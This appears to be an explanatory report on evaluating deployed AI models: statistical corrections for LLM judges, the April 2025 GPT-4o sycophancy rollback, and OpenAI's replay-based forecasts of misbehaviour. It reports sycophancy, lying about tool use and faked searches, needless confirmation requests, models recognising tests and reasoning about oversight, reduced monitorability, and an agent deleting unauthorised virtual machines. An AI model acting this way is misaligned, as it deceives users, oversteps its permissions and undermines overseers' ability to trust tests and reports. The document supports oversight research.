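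Judges make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) lists several that other researchers have found: models tend to favour their own output, longer replies and replies with lists, and the order of two replies can affect which one they prefer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and errors caused by what the judge does or doesn't know. A judge that learned the same outdated policy as the assistant might pass the answer about flood damage, which is a good reason to put the current policy in the judge's prompt.

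Published agreement rates are a poor substitute for the insurer's own check. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* reports that in an early test, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. The much newer GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of the chatbot comparisons in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). Both figures measure agreement about which reply people preferred, and people disagree more about that than about whether a policy covers hail.

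### From flags to an error rate

Let e be the assistant's true error rate, c the share of wrong replies that the judge catches, and f the share of right replies that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports an error rate of

reported rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If the true rate is 24%, this is 0.24 × 80% + 0.76 × 10% = 26.8%. The judge misses 4.8% of all replies that it should have flagged, and flags 7.6% that it should have passed, so its total is 2.8 points too high. Solving the equation for e removes the error:

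e = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f) = (26.8% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 24%

This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval. The paper also shows that the direction of a judge's bias depends on the model it is grading. The insurer's judge overstates the error rate of any assistant that is wrong less than a third of the time, and understates it for those that are wrong more often.

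Uncorrected verdicts also make improvements look smaller. If a new version reduced the true error rate from 24% to 10%, the judge's reported rate would fall from 26.8% to 17%, or 9.8 points instead of 14. Every true difference is multiplied by c − f, here 0.7, and the correction divides by the same number. If a judge caught 40% of errors and flagged 30% of good replies, the divisor would be 0.1, and a one-point error in the reported rate would become a ten-point error in the estimate.

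### Reusing a correction on another model

Lee and colleagues show that a correction measured on one version of the assistant still works on a later version with a different share of right replies, provided that c and f stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition by having two judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

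The judges graded both models about equally well on mathematics, but not on biology. There, the judge Mistral Large had a c − f of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than flagging at random. Applying the same correction to both models then gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

Something similar could happen to the insurer if a new version is wrong just as often but writes more persuasively. Suppose the judge catches only 60% of its errors. The judge would flag 22% of replies instead of 26.8%, and the old correction would turn this into an error rate of 17%. The insurer would see a 7-point improvement where there was none. To avoid this, the insurer has to label some replies from each version it wants to compare.

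This is needed even when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of replies can misestimate an assistant's accuracy by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 87.6% agreement, that is 12.4 points for each assistant. In the worst case, uncorrected verdicts could put two assistants in the wrong order even if their true accuracies were almost 25 points apart.

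### Using judges to find rare failures

The correction helps little with rare failures. Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's details in one reply in 1,000, and a judge built to detect this catches 80% of such replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 replies, it will flag 80 of the 100 real failures and 999 harmless replies, so only about 7% of its flags will be correct.

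To recover the true rate of 0.1%, the insurer would have to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If it had measured the 1% on 1,000 harmless replies, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. But staff can still read the 1,079 flagged replies instead of all 100,000, and find 80 privacy breaches to investigate.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a broader search of this kind at OpenAI. Reasoning models acted as judges and looked through past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, without being told which failures to expect. They considered whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, quoted evidence from the conversation, and grouped similar cases. OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it.

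One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether it should clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. A judge that saw only the request and the code might have passed the reply. In another conversation, no single reply was bad enough to fail a test, but ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight turns in a row, until the user asked it to stop.

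Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan also compared the judges' severity ratings, from 0 to 7, with labels from human experts. Of three OpenAI models, GPT-5 came closest to the experts, followed by the older o3 and then the even older o1. The newer judges were also better at finding real problems without raising false alarms.

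This is good evidence that better models make better judges, but it doesn't show what share of their flags in live traffic are real, because the test set deliberately contained a larger share of problem conversations than real traffic does. If half the replies in a test set were privacy breaches, about 99% of the flags from the insurer's privacy judge would be real, compared with 7% in live traffic. A search that starts from unhappy users can also miss mistakes that please users, such as telling a customer that flood damage is covered when it isn't.

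### Ratings, rephrasing and abandonment

Some customers click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while others rephrase their question or leave. These reactions come from the people the system is meant to serve and need no grading, but each depends on more than the quality of the reply. A customer who rephrases a question may have received a useless answer, or may have noticed that they forgot to name the policy. One who leaves after the first reply may have found what they needed, or may have given up and phoned instead. The insurer can separate some of these cases by checking whether the customer called about the same loss later that day.

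Ratings are explicit, but few people give them, and those who do may not know whether the answer was right. Suppose customers give a thumbs-down to 3% of wrong replies and to 1% of right ones, usually because those right replies said the policy doesn't pay. With 2,400 wrong replies and 7,600 right ones a month, the insurer would receive 148 thumbs-down, and more than half of them (76) would be for right replies. 97% of the wrong replies would get no thumbs-down.

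The assistant could improve its ratings by telling more customers that they were covered. The insurer would discover the mistakes only when it refused their claims. Comparing the assistant's answer with the outcome of the claim gives a much better signal than a rating, but the outcome can take months to arrive and exists only for customers who go on to claim.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

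OpenAI had this problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

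OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In reinforcement learning, reward signals rate the replies a model writes, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

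Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a few users and compares their reactions with other users'. Its measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it.

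The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test results and a positive reaction from users. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

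The A/B test avoided both faults that Jain and colleagues found in labelled sets, because it used new messages from real users. Its result was still wrong because it measured whether people liked the replies, not whether the replies were good for them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also used in both training and the test, so the test was poorly suited to detecting any harm from training on them. OpenAI did not make this last point. It also reported no experiment that separated the new reward signal from the other changes, so the signal's exact role is uncertain.

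Live use did expose the problem, though, within about three days of the wide release, after the offline tests had missed it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said at first that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when an A/B test looked good. Sheahan's later search also used people's reactions, but only to decide which conversations to examine, and users' moods were not a training target.

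### Combining labels with a judge's verdicts

The 250 labelled replies are themselves an estimate of the assistant's error rate. The claims handlers found 60 wrong, or 24%, with a margin of 5.3 points. The judge has also graded the other 9,750 replies from that month. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two:

estimate = J − (j − h)

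Here J is the error rate the judge reports on the unlabelled replies, j is the rate it reports on the labelled ones, and h is the rate people found on those same labelled replies. The part in brackets is the judge's average error on the small sample, which the method subtracts from the result on the large one.

In the labelled sample, the judge flagged 26.8% of replies as wrong and people found 24% wrong, so the judge overestimates by 2.8 points on average. Suppose the judge flags 28.8% of the unlabelled replies. The combined estimate is then 28.8% − 2.8% = 26%. This is higher than 24% because the judge flagged a larger share of the unlabelled replies than of the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly fewer wrong replies than usual.

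The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − person) ÷ n + variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ N)

where n is the number of labelled replies and N the number of unlabelled ones. With thousands of unlabelled replies, the second term is tiny, and the margin depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary from reply to reply. A bad judge makes the interval wider but not invalid. The method does require both samples to be random draws from the same traffic, and nobody may have used the labelled replies to tune the judge.

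A refinement called PPI++ multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight λ, which it chooses to make the margin as small as possible:

estimate = h + λ × (J − j)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight for the insurer is about 0.63, which gives 24% + 0.63 × 2 = 25.3%. The margins for the different methods, calculated for a true error rate of 24%, are as follows:

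| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 replies | 0.9 points, around a figure 2.8 points too high |
| 250 labels alone | 5.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.4 points |
| The same with the best weight | 3.9 points |

The judge alone looks by far the most precise, but its interval doesn't contain the true rate. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found the same problem in real machine translation data in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. With one model as judge, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time.

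The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's two error rates and doesn't use the fact that 60 of the 250 replies were wrong. It would be the better choice if the labelled replies were not a random sample, for example if the insurer had picked many wrong ones to measure the judge's catch rate.

### How many labels a judge can save

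Without the judge, the insurer would need about 450 labels to reach a margin of 3.9 points. The judge saves 200 labels (44%), or about 33 hours of a claims handler's time each month. With an unlimited supply of unlabelled replies, the saving equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, which is 46% for this judge.

Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving can't exceed half when the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task. More exactly, the limit applies if

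50% ≤ judge's agreement with people ≤ model's accuracy

In that case the squared correlation is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each label, however many replies it grades. The proof covers right-or-wrong verdicts, random samples, and any unbiased method that uses only the verdicts, not the content of the messages. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead.

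This limit does not apply to the insurer's judge, because the judge agrees with people on 87.6% of replies and the assistant is right on only 76%. A judge that caught 95% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of good replies could save about 76% of the labels. But the saving falls as the assistant improves. If the assistant's accuracy rose to 90%, the current judge would agree with people on 89% of replies, so the limit would apply and the saving would be only 31%. An insurer that upgrades its assistant but not its judge will need more labels from its claims handlers to get the same benefit.

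A judge's rate of agreement with people is, by itself, a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 10% of its replies and a judge flags 10% of them at random. The judge's estimate of the error rate is correct and it agrees with people on 82% of replies, but it saves no labels, because its verdicts contain no information about which replies are wrong.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge to a labelled sample helped less than doubling the number of labels would have in nearly every case. The exception was when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was below this limit even when the judge graded some models slightly worse than itself. Earlier studies had also rarely found gains equivalent to more than 50% extra labels.

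The main way around the limit is to make judging easier than answering. The insurer's assistant has to find the right policy clause, while a judge with the clause in its prompt only has to apply it. A judge could also see the claim's outcome. But even with a very good judge, the insurer still needs some labels, so the premise that evaluators need no new labels is false for answers about cover.

### Simpler sampling, and small samples

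Later work suggests that the insurer can get most of the benefit without a formula. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted replies into bands by the judge's score, had people label the same proportion of each band, and averaged the labels, weighting each band by its size. On three sets of human preferences, sampling without these bands gave squared errors 7% to 62% larger. With ten bands, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

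A right-or-wrong judge produces just two bands. The insurer would label 67 replies that the judge flagged and 183 that it passed. If 48 of the flagged replies and 12 of the passed ones turned out to be wrong, the estimate would be 0.268 × 48/67 + 0.732 × 12/183 = 24%, with a margin of 3.9 points, the same as from the weighted formula.

Labelling the bands in proportion to their size is safer than spending more of the labels on replies where the judge is unsure. Liu and colleagues tried the second approach on 19 question-answering systems, and the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. It increased the error when the judge was confident about replies on which people's verdicts varied.

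Small samples can also make the more elaborate methods less accurate. *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that PPI++ relies heavily on the labelled sample even with unlimited unlabelled data, so it may choose a bad weight if that sample is very small. Dividing a small sample into too many bands has a similar effect. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, spreading 100 labels over 40 bands left 30 bands with two labels each, and using fewer bands gave a smaller error.

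Most of these methods also assume that the sampling plan doesn't depend on the results so far, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. If the insurer sees several errors about water damage and then labels more messages on that subject, it can no longer use the ordinary interval. It should keep these extra labels separate from the random sample.

### A monthly routine for the insurer

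These pieces fit together into a routine. Each month, the insurer sorts its live messages into single and complicated ones, and has the judge grade every reply. It then draws 250 replies at random from the four resulting groups, in proportion to their size. If the judge's error rates are the same for both kinds of message, the sample would look like this:

| Kind of message | Judge's verdict | Share of traffic | Replies to label |
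|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Flagged | 9% | 23 |
| Single | Passed | 46% | 114 |
| Complicated | Flagged | 17% | 44 |
| Complicated | Passed | 28% | 69 |

Two claims handlers label these replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives the month's error rate, with a margin of about 3.7 points. The labels also help correct for the judge's mistakes, because they show what share of the flagged replies were right and what share of the passed ones were wrong. If those shares change noticeably between months, either the judge or the traffic has changed, and someone needs to read the replies to find out which.

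The handlers should also write down the right answer to each message instead of only marking the assistant's reply. A right answer can be used to grade replies from any later version of the assistant, while a mark applies to only one reply. Having the right answer also makes the judge's work much easier, since the judge only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing.

The mix of messages changes from month to month, so the insurer also needs a fixed set for comparing versions. Four months of labels would provide 1,000 messages, about as many as Miller's example required to detect a 3-point difference. Both versions should answer all of them. Gao and colleagues found that giving the two systems different inputs increased the variance of such comparisons by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset, even when automatic scores were also used.

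The fixed messages must stay out of training data and prompts, but later months' messages can go into training once the insurer has used them for its estimate. When a policy changes, the handlers have to update the recorded answers or remove the affected messages.

Even a well-kept fixed set gradually becomes less useful, because customers start to ask about other things and developers keep choosing versions by their scores on the same 1,000 messages. The monthly live samples help detect this. If a new version gains 5 points on the fixed set but shows no improvement over the next three months of live samples, the insurer should suspect that its developers have tuned the assistant to the fixed set, and should replace that set with more recent messages.

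## Replaying real conversations: forecasts checked against deployment

The insurer can learn from its monthly samples that a new version of the assistant is worse, but only after customers have used it. If 1% of the new version's replies wrongly promise flood cover, about 50 customers will receive such a promise in the first two weeks, and some of them may cancel extra cover that they need. People had been using OpenAI's GPT-4o update for about three days by the time the company recognised that it was sycophantic. Releasing a version to a few users first limits the harm but still exposes those users to it.

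Replay lets a developer take the measurement before release. The developer gives the new model the opening of a past real conversation, has it write the next reply, and grades that reply without sending it to a user. Suppose a customer wrote "kitchen flooded, am I ok??" to an insurer, the old assistant asked for the policy number, and the customer supplied it. The insurer would keep those three messages and have the new model write the next reply in place of the old assistant's. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation.

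### The five steps

Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's procedure as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate, the model awaiting release, write the next reply under conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
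4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs in the replies. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Few evaluations include anything like the last step. An ordinary evaluation score isn't a prediction, so later events can't contradict it the way they can contradict a forecast of 20 lies per 100,000 replies. OpenAI checks whether the audit missed any new kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast came to the actual rate.

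Each replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how the customer with the flooded kitchen would have responded to the new version's answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How OpenAI tested the method

The study covered four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding those from business accounts and from users who had opted out of training. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

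The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests in early March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which the team made after the release but before seeing the outcomes.

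Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. The first assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. The second uses a set of hard prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on this set for launch decisions, and it covered only nine kinds of disallowed content.

### What the forecasts got right

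In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a behaviour involving disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all tracked behaviours, replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. No model produced extremist content on those prompts, so they gave no direction of change for that category. Excluding the ties, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

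Replay was right in five of the 13 cases where the hard prompts failed, and the hard prompts were never right where replay failed. If the two methods were equally good, all five of these differences would favour the same method about one time in 16, so replay probably has an advantage, but 13 cases are too few to show how large it is. The one large change that replay got wrong was a rise in sexual content from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Both methods had predicted a fall.

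Replay also estimates the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of behaviour and release.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are common in every model and others are always rare. The replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 alone have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates, while repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have given about 0.87.

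### What they got wrong

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning rejects | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
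| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. However, replay predicted almost exactly the threefold increase in how often the model lied about its tools, which no forecast based on the previous rate could have done.

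To combine all 20 behaviours into one test, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result:

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of replies with the behaviour among the N that the team graded. On average, the loss is lowest when p is the true rate. The team's main registered prediction was that replay would have a lower average loss than the previous model's rates. The comparison changed as the team revised its forecasts and corrected errors:

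| Version of the analysis | Beat the previous rates | p-value | Beat the hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

A p-value of 0.66 does not support the main prediction. If replay had no advantage, a result at least this favourable would occur about two thirds of the time. The gains and losses on lying about tools and on false statements of fact almost cancelled out, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

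Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a transcription error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of false statements of fact at 74 instead of 267.7, which made replay look better than it was. Another fixed a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. They therefore warn against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation that replay beats hard prompts, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

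The hard prompts were also a weak baseline in one respect. The team converted scores on them to rates in real traffic using a separate line for each category, fitted to results from just three earlier models. The prompts were past failures, so they provide little information about a new model that passes them all. GPT-5.4 gave no bad replies to those about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The replay forecast was 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

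OpenAI stresses that replay did better where it mattered most, on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay's forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was for 8 of these 11 behaviours, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Selecting the large changes afterwards also favours replay, because the previous rate is off by at least a factor of 1.5 for all of them.

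Replay may still be useful as a warning. If it predicts that a behaviour will become much more common, the developer can investigate before the release. This works only if false alarms are rare, and the study doesn't report how often a large predicted change failed to occur.

### Environment error and message error

A forecast can fail because the replay conditions differ from the live service, or because users of the new model send different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two after the release by having GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations as well as GPT-5.2's:

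forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay on old messages ÷ replay on new messages) × (replay on new messages ÷ actual rate)

The first ratio is the error from the change in messages, and the second is the error from the environment. Suppose the insurer replays last month's messages and forecasts that 1.2% of the new assistant's replies will misquote the customer's excess, but the actual rate after launch is 3%. The insurer then replays the messages that arrived after launch and gets 1.5%. The change in messages made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.25 (1.5 ÷ 1.2), and the environment made it too low by a further factor of 2 (3 ÷ 1.5). Multiplied together, these give the full 2.5-fold error. If the two errors had been in opposite directions, they would have partly cancelled, and the forecast could have looked accurate despite both.

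For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors, including most of the error in the calculator hacking forecast. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the sampling software and the live service's, which OpenAI has since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the old messages came from roughly the previous two months, and drift in what people ask could matter more after a major new feature.

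OpenAI has since found a way to reduce the effect of environment errors. In its GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026, OpenAI compared two replays of the same GPT-5.5 conversations, one by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by GPT-5.5 itself. If the artificial environment halves the rate of some behaviour in both replays, the relative difference between the models is still correct. The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would make about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task and conceal uncertainty 10% less. These predictions are tentative, because OpenAI used a lenient threshold for significance and did not correct for testing many behaviours.

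The same document reports a problem with the fifth step for GPT-5.5. OpenAI made forecasts before the model's April release by replaying GPT-5.4's traffic, but then changed its replay software so much that it considered a fair check of them "infeasible". It says it will prioritise such checks in future. For now, the evidence that replay forecasts come true in ChatGPT comes only from releases up to GPT-5.4, and only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes.

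### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Grading prompts can only be used to count behaviours somebody has already thought of, so the audit in the third step matters as much as the forecasts. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour OpenAI knew of in these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before the release. The fault didn't have to be present in the older model's conversations, because GPT-5.1 produced it when writing its own replies.

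This is one success, on a fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real traffic found nothing new above the threshold of about 0.003%, which corresponds to about 20 examples in the sample of 700,000 conversations. The threshold assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the study did not test that assumption.

### Whether models recognise replay as a test

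Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a test misleading even if the questions are new and typical of real use, because the model may behave better in the test than it does with users. For example, an assistant that notices the made-up policy number 12345678 might check the policy wording more carefully than usual.

Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched that reasoning for metagaming, which OpenAI researchers define more broadly as reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. For example, reasoning about whether hidden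 tests will catch a shortcut is metagaming, whether or not the model believes it is in a test.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

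Replayed conversations were much closer to real use than any group of traditional tests, both in how often the classifier labelled them as tests and in how often the model metagamed. They were also much closer than the alignment tests in how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test. Capability tests produced no such mentions, as expected, since they don't measure alignment. The classifier seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. So the near-perfect detection of traditional tests doesn't mean that models could detect a more carefully disguised one.

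GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations in this comparison. In a real forecast, the candidate model continues a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and the change in style could reveal that the conversation is a replay. Longer conversations would contain more such clues. The comparison also can't show whether a model has information that it doesn't write down.

Models may become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training did not include such tests. In a test where the model could falsify a log, later training reduced metagaming, or reasoning about oversight, from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave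 well for good reasons or had only stopped verbalising its thoughts about oversight.

Several of the 20 forecasts depend on the same written reasoning. A grader can catch a model stating what it believes to be false only if the model reveals that belief. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer can infer less about its behaviour from what it writes. If a new model reveals less of what it believes than the old one did, a forecast can show an improvement that hasn't happened, and the check after release will show the same false improvement.

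### Replaying conversations that use tools

Suppose the insurer's assistant can open claims and order repairs. If the insurer let a new version do so during a replay, a plumber might be sent to a house whose pipes have already been fixed. If the insurer blocked those actions, the assistant would get errors that don't occur in real use. The outside world has also changed since the original conversation.

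OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-5.5 replayed the last part of tasks that GPT-5.4 had carried out. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, the second model wrote the response. The second model had access to the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only versions of network services.

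A third model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned both the simulation and the detector over eight rounds, so the 49.5% figure applies to that particular detector. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the detector for the replays of that model, it picked the simulation 42% of the time.

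The replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions than GPT-5.5 that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case from internal use, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and deleted files. When OpenAI monitored the model's internal use, it found an increase similar in size to the predicted one, though the absolute rate stayed low. This supports the forecast, but some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the older model's traffic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 Codex tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

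Companies outside the AI industry can use a simpler version. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. The agent chooses which tools to call, but tools that would change something return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated runs takes less than ten minutes. The simulations have revealed failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. Nubank uses the results to decide which versions to try with live customers, not to forecast live performance.

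### What outsiders can do with public logs

Outside researchers, regulators and rival companies can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To measure how much accuracy they lose as a result, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT use from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, a small but statistically significant improvement over chance.

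That is a good result for messages that were two to three years old. With WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 hacked its calculator at about the same rate as in real use, although the log predates the model by more than a year. But the log and the forecasts both concern ChatGPT, so WildChat might work less well for another company's users.

Sheahan and Carroll ran a larger version of the test, which added the older models o3 and GPT-5. Their figures differ from the paper's for this reason. They also tested what happens if the grader can't read the model's reasoning, since outsiders usually can't:

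| Average error on forms of misconduct | Paper, three models | Blog post, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Grader reads the reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Grader sees only replies and tool calls | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

Hiding the reasoning made the forecasts modestly less accurate on average, and in the paper the difference was not statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled. Across all the behaviours in the blog post, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. An outsider could use these forecasts to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check a company's claim that a failure had become 30% less frequent.

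Sheahan and Carroll also report that errors in forecasts from WildChat were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely linked to agentic behaviour as for the rest. This can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6-fold figure. An error factor is never below 1, so the six must have averaged at least 37-fold, and because they make up most of the misconduct categories, the overall average would be above 3.6. A few very large errors may have raised one average much more than the other. Either way, a log of short chats is a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do with somebody's files.

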